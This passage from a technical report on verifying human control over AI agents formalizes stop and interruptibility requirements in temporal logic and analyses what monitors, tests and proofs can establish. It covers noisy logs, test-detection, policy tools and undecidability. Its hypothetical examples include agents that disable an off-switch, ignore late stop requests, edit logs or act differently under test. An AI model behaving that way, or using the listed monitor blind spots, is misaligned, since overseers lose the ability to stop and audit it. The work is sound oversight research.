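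| | C2: no added loss of control | E(meter) after acting ≤ E(meter) after doing nothing | Comparison of averages | An action that is too risky in the model |
| | C3: corrigible sub-agents | C1 to C3 for each sub-agent | As for C1 and C2 | A sub-agent that breaks C1 or C2 |
| | C4: otherwise do the task | Highest task utility within C1 to C3 | Comparison with other policies | A better permitted policy |
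| *Revisiting the shutdown problem* | Shut down on request if catastrophe would follow | G((r ∧ c) → F o) | Liveness | No record alone |
| | Do not try to prevent such requests | G(c → ¬(AI tries to prevent a request)) | Safety, if states record c and intentions | Evidence of one attempt, and of c |
| Singapore principle | People can stop it at any point | G v | Safety | One state without a working stop |
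| | People can reverse its actions at any point | AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩F(action undone), for each action | Possibility (forced) | One action that nobody can undo |
| | It cannot tamper | G ¬(AI tampers) | Safety | One act of tampering |
| Li and colleagues | Authority | G(conflict → higher priority wins) | Safety | One conflict that the lower priority wins |
| | Interruptibility | G(r → F≤k o) | Safety | One missed deadline |
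| | Runtime enforceability | G(prohibited action attempted → blocked) | Safety | One prohibited action that gets through |
| | Persistence | G(restriction → (compliance W lifted)) | Safety | One breach before people lift the restriction |
| | Auditability | G(control event → logged) | Safety | One event missing from the log |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A stop button is available | G v | Safety | One state without a working button |
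| | The system halts safely | G(r → F(safe halt)) | Liveness | No record alone |
| Chin and colleagues | People can set, change and achieve goals | AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩F g, for each goal g | Possibility (forced), with a probability | A model in which some goal is out of reach |
| Allegrini and colleagues | HP15: a reply is "always possible" | EF(reply), as written | Possibility at the start only | A model in which no run contains a reply |

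## What tests, monitors and proofs can conclude

A supplier who promises that people can stop a coding agent might offer a monitor's log, a series of test runs or a mathematical proof as evidence. A monitor covers one run up to the present. Tests cover many runs, each of finite length, and a proof covers every run of a model of the system, including infinite ones.

### Three verdicts

A monitor is a program that reads the states of a run as they occur. After each state, it reports "violated" if no continuation of the run can meet the requirement, "satisfied" if every continuation meets it, and "not yet known" otherwise. Once it reports "violated" or "satisfied", later states cannot change that verdict.

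Peled and Havelund (2019), in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, classify requirements by whether a monitor can detect violation or compliance from a finite prefix of a run. A requirement is "always finitely refutable", and therefore a safety property, if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, meaning one after which no continuation can comply. It is "never finitely refutable", and therefore a liveness property, if no run has a bad prefix. It is "sometimes finitely refutable" if some violating runs have a bad prefix but others do not. Similarly, a requirement is "always", "sometimes" or "never finitely satisfiable" depending on whether all, only some or none of the runs that comply have a prefix that guarantees compliance.

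The table applies both scales to requirements from earlier sections. Here v means "the stop action is available", r "someone issues a stop request", o "the AI is off", a "the AI starts a new action" and h "humans hold decision authority".

| Requirement | Finitely refutable | Finitely satisfiable | Verdicts a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| G v: the stop action is always available | always | never | violated |
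| G(r → F≤k o): every stop request takes effect within k steps | always | never | violated |
| G(r → (¬a U o)): after a request, no new action until the AI is off, and it does turn off | sometimes | never | violated |
| F h: humans regain authority at least once | never | always | satisfied |
| F≤k h: humans regain authority within k steps of the start | always | always | violated or satisfied |
| G F h: humans regain authority again and again | never | never | none |
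| F G h: humans eventually regain authority for good | never | never | none |

A monitor can only ever report "not yet known" for G F h and F G h, because no finite record can confirm or refute them. Amjad and colleagues show that the same is true of "every request is eventually acknowledged", so no monitor is useful for it.

For the stop rule in the third row, a monitor can detect violations only of the part that forbids new actions, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the AI will turn off.

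### When no verdict can come any more

Suppose a contract requires humans to approve an AI system in the first state and to regain authority again and again after that. A monitor reports a violation at once if the approval is missing. Otherwise, only the recurring requirement, G F h, remains, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. Researchers call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a verdict in finite time. Peled and Havelund provide algorithms that check, before and during a run, which verdicts are still possible. If none are, an operator can stop waiting for the monitor and look for other evidence.

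Under a common definition, a requirement is "monitorable" if it has no ugly prefixes, which means that a verdict always remains possible but may never come. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that all safety properties are monitorable, as are their negations, such as F h. Some other requirements are also monitorable, including the stop rule, because after any prefix someone could issue a request and the AI could break the rule by starting a new action. But if the AI stays idle after a request, the monitor never reaches the verdict that the rule was broken.

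Amjad and colleagues prove that the ordinary meaning of a temporal formula, which concerns infinite runs, corresponds exactly to a meaning based on the prefixes that settle whether the formula holds. Engineers can therefore use the same logic to write a requirement for a system in continuing service and to monitor that requirement on finite records.

They also prove that a common monitoring method called "formula progression" is correct. After each state, the monitor replaces the formula with what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, after an unanswered stop request, G(r → F o) becomes "the AI eventually turns off, and every later request also eventually takes effect". The monitor reports a verdict once the remaining formula is true of every run or of none.

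To reach each verdict as early as possible, the monitor has to recognize all such formulas, which can take a lot of computation. A simpler program may reach some verdicts late. For example, it might not detect that "the AI is off at the next step, or it is not" is always true until it has read the next state.

None of this produces a verdict on G F h. Amjad and colleagues discuss an alternative that adds two provisional verdicts, "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", which treat the record so far as if it were complete. For G(r → F o), "presumably violated" means that some request is still unanswered, which an operator would want to know. For G F h and F G h, the provisional verdict depends only on whether humans hold authority in the latest state, so it doesn't indicate whether they will regain or keep it.

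### Unreliable readings

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor receives every state correctly. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study what a monitor can conclude when readings may be wrong, missing or out of order. If at most l readings are wrong, m + l is the smallest number of reports of a condition that guarantees it occurred at least m times.

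If up to two readings can be wrong, a monitor needs three readings that show human authority to confirm F h. It also needs three readings that show the stop action missing to refute G v, so it can no longer be sure of a real outage that appears in only one reading.

Proving that a deadline was missed takes even more evidence. Suppose a requirement allows humans to be without authority for at most two steps in a row. If every reading is correct, three consecutive readings of no authority prove a violation. If one reading could be wrong, proving a violation takes six in a row. Five are not enough because the middle reading could be the wrong one, which would leave only two steps without authority on either side.

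The limit l applies to the whole run, which is a strong assumption for a system that runs for years. If a sensor makes one error in every thousand readings, its errors will eventually exceed any fixed limit. The theorems cover deliberate changes as well as accidents, but if the AI can edit the log, it's hard to justify any limit.

A second channel can help establish an order of events that neither channel could establish alone. Suppose each record contains one event, one channel may swap two neighbouring records, and the other may alter a single record. If both report "request, approval, irreversible action", a theorem by Ferguson and colleagues implies that the first two records are correct, so the approval came before the action.

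Real monitors for AI agents also have to translate raw logs into the terms their rules use. On 152 labelled runs, *VIGIL* detected 95.8% of violations, but 10.4% of its alarms were false, even though a finite record can show that the rules it checked were broken. *VIGIL* also monitors only the agent's tool calls, so it misses anything a script does that the log does not record.

### Do practical policies need liveness?

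Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that checks an agent's workflow before deployment and can also monitor it in use. The workflow is a graph of steps such as language model calls, tool calls and human reviews. They wrote 15 policies, drawing on sources such as EU data protection law and industry security standards, and expressed all 15 in a small policy language that covers only safety properties.

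This could mean that people who deploy agents rarely need liveness. However, *Agentproof* gives some familiar formulas a weaker meaning. One policy is "draft email → F human review", which normally means that a review eventually follows every draft. In *Agentproof*, an agent violates it only by drafting another email before a review, so an agent that drafts one email and never gets a review complies. The tool's version of "until" can also hold even if the awaited event never happens.

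At least seven of the 15 policies use forms that normally require something to happen eventually. The tool can treat them as safety properties only because it drops that requirement. The language also cannot refer to earlier events, and the policy on approving deployments puts the approval after the deployment, although human control requires approval first.

Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they designed both the language and the policies, so they were unlikely to propose policies that did not fit the language. They also chose the policies to cover every form in the language. Allegrini and colleagues used a notation that can express liveness properties, and 15 of their 30 requirements were liveness properties.

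The restriction is justified because a program that blocks an agent's actions needs a moment at which to block them, and a requirement that no prefix of a run can refute never provides one. *VIGIL* has the same restriction. It judges obligations that depend on a later step only when the run ends, which does not work for an agent that runs indefinitely.

Xavier and colleagues also needed to check a property beyond safety. A separate part of their tool checks that every step the workflow can reach has some path to an exit. This is the possibility property AG EF(exit), which has the same form as "humans can always regain authority". The check found a brainstorming workflow whose agents took turns forever with no way to finish. The 15-out-of-15 result therefore seems to reflect what is convenient to monitor more than what people need.

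### What clean tests show

Suppose testers run a coding agent 300 times for 1,000 steps each. They issue a stop request in every run, and the agent never misses its deadline. Let p be the probability that it fails in a run like these. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent's probability of failure p is 1% per run, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is about 4.9%. A higher p would make a clean record even less likely, so testers who see no failures in 300 runs can report a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on p. After n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

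The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time. The difference matters if developers keep testing new versions until one passes. If ten versions each fail in 1% of runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through 300 runs without a failure. The developers would then report a bound that looks as reliable as one from a single attempt.

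A bound of 1% may also be too high, because a company that runs the agent 10,000 times a year could still see about 100 failures.

The bound applies only to conditions similar to those tested. Running the same short task 300 times gives little evidence of how the agent responds to a stop request in the middle of a database migration. An agent that can recognize a test may also behave differently in real use.

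The bound also does not cover steps after step 1,000. An agent that ignores every stop request from then on would pass all 300 tests. Adding up the 300,000 failure-free steps to conclude that failures happen less than once in 100,000 steps is valid only if the risk is the same at every step. An agent that gradually collects permissions may become riskier the longer it runs.

Requirements without a deadline are harder to test. A test run can confirm F h but not refute it, and it can neither confirm nor refute G F h or F G h. Testers therefore have to choose a deadline and test whether the system meets it.

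### Requirements with probabilities

A drafter who accepts some risk can state the acceptable probability in the requirement. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends safety and liveness to such requirements. A single run cannot show a violation, because an unlikely event can happen even when its probability is acceptable. The paper therefore replaces prefixes with finite-depth trees, like those of Manolios and Trefler, and adds the probability of each branch. Every violation of a safety property shows in such a tree. For a liveness property, every such tree can be extended to satisfy the property.

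Two of their formulas make useful control requirements. In the following versions, Pr stands for probability and L for the locked-out state:

- Pr(F L) ≤ 0.01: the probability that humans are ever locked out is at most 1%.
- Pr(F h) ≥ 0.5: the probability that humans ever regain authority is at least 50%.

The limit on lockouts is a safety property. If the total probability of a lockout is above 1%, the probability of a lockout within some finite number of steps is also above 1%, so a tree of that depth is enough to show the violation. The requirement on regaining authority is a liveness property, because humans could still regain authority after the end of any finite tree.

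Suppose a requirement limits the probability of a lockout to 1%, and humans are locked out in nine of 300 independent test runs. If the system met the requirement, nine or more lockouts would occur at most about 0.4% of the time, so the result is strong evidence of a violation. Tests can't provide such evidence against a requirement that humans eventually regain authority, because even if humans lacked authority throughout all 300 runs, they might regain it later. Katoen and colleagues note that statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities by sampling runs, is limited to safety properties for similar reasons. Adding a deadline solves the problem, since testers can estimate the probability that humans regain authority within, for example, 1,000 steps.

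Small changes of wording can also change the class, so "at most 1%" is a safety property but "less than 1%" is not. If the probability of a first lockout is 0.5% at the first step and halves at each later step, the total is exactly 1%, which violates "less than 1%", but the total up to any finite depth is below 1%. "Less than 1%" is not a liveness property either, because a system that starts in L has already violated it. No test could detect such a small difference, so a drafter can write "at most" with no practical loss.

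### What a proof can cover

Tests can miss a fault that a check of every path would find. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random runs of each workflow, and in one case all ten avoided a path that lacked a required human review. Their tool, which checks the whole workflow graph, found that path. But for one of the frameworks it covers, the tool identifies human reviews by looking for "human" in the name of a step. If a developer used that word in the name of an automated step, the tool could report a human review where there is none.

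Checking every path is possible because the graph is finite, but no general method exists for checking agents that can run arbitrary programs. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi considers attackers who can modify an agent. Proposition 4 states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility, which includes shutting down on request and leaving the off-switch alone.

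The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. For any program, one can build an agent that behaves perfectly while running the program in the background, one step at a time, but disables its off-switch if the program ever stops. The agent violates corrigibility exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could decide, for every agent, whether it violates corrigibility would also solve the halting problem.

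This does not rule out proofs about particular agents. An engineer can design an agent to be easy to prove things about, for example by sending every new action through a dispatcher that closes after a stop request. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle someone could check all their states, but this is little help in practice because one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

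Nayebi's Proposition 5 shows that the question is decidable for a fixed number of steps. If the agent makes no random choices and its inputs are known, we can run it for that long. But if two things could happen at each step, there are about 10³⁰ possible runs of 100 steps, far too many to check one by one. Nayebi shows that a randomized method can do this check efficiently, with a small probability of error. As with tests, the result does not cover the steps after the limit.

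### Why "eventually" is harder to prove

If an agent can violate a safety property, searching all possible runs of one step, then two steps, and so on will eventually find a violation, provided that only finitely many things can happen at each step. If the agent can never violate the property, the search continues forever, and the people running it may never learn whether to stop. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe, but no method finds a proof for every safe agent.

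Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank statements by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "There is a step at which the agent violates the rule" is at level Σ₁, and "At every step, the agent obeys the rule" is at level Π₁. "For every request, there is a later step at which the agent meets it" alternates once, so it is at level Π₂.

To see why this is harder, suppose people ask an agent to return accounts 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. When someone asks for account n, the agent starts a program with n as its input and returns the account once the program stops. It handles all requests in parallel. The agent meets every request if and only if the program stops for every input. A search can confirm that the agent meets one request, but it can't confirm this for infinitely many. It also can't confirm that the agent will never meet a request, because the program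 might stop at the next step.

Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always confirm that an agent eventually meets every request. It could check the requests one by one and would eventually find one that the agent never meets, if one exists. If the agent meets them all, the machine would keep checking forever. A deadline of k steps makes the problem easier, because a search can then find any request that the agent fails to meet in time.

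A computer can check any of the temporal formulas in the table above on a finite model of who controls which accounts, so the same difficulty does not arise there. It can also check whether humans can force a return to authority from every reachable state, which no test or monitor can establish without a model.
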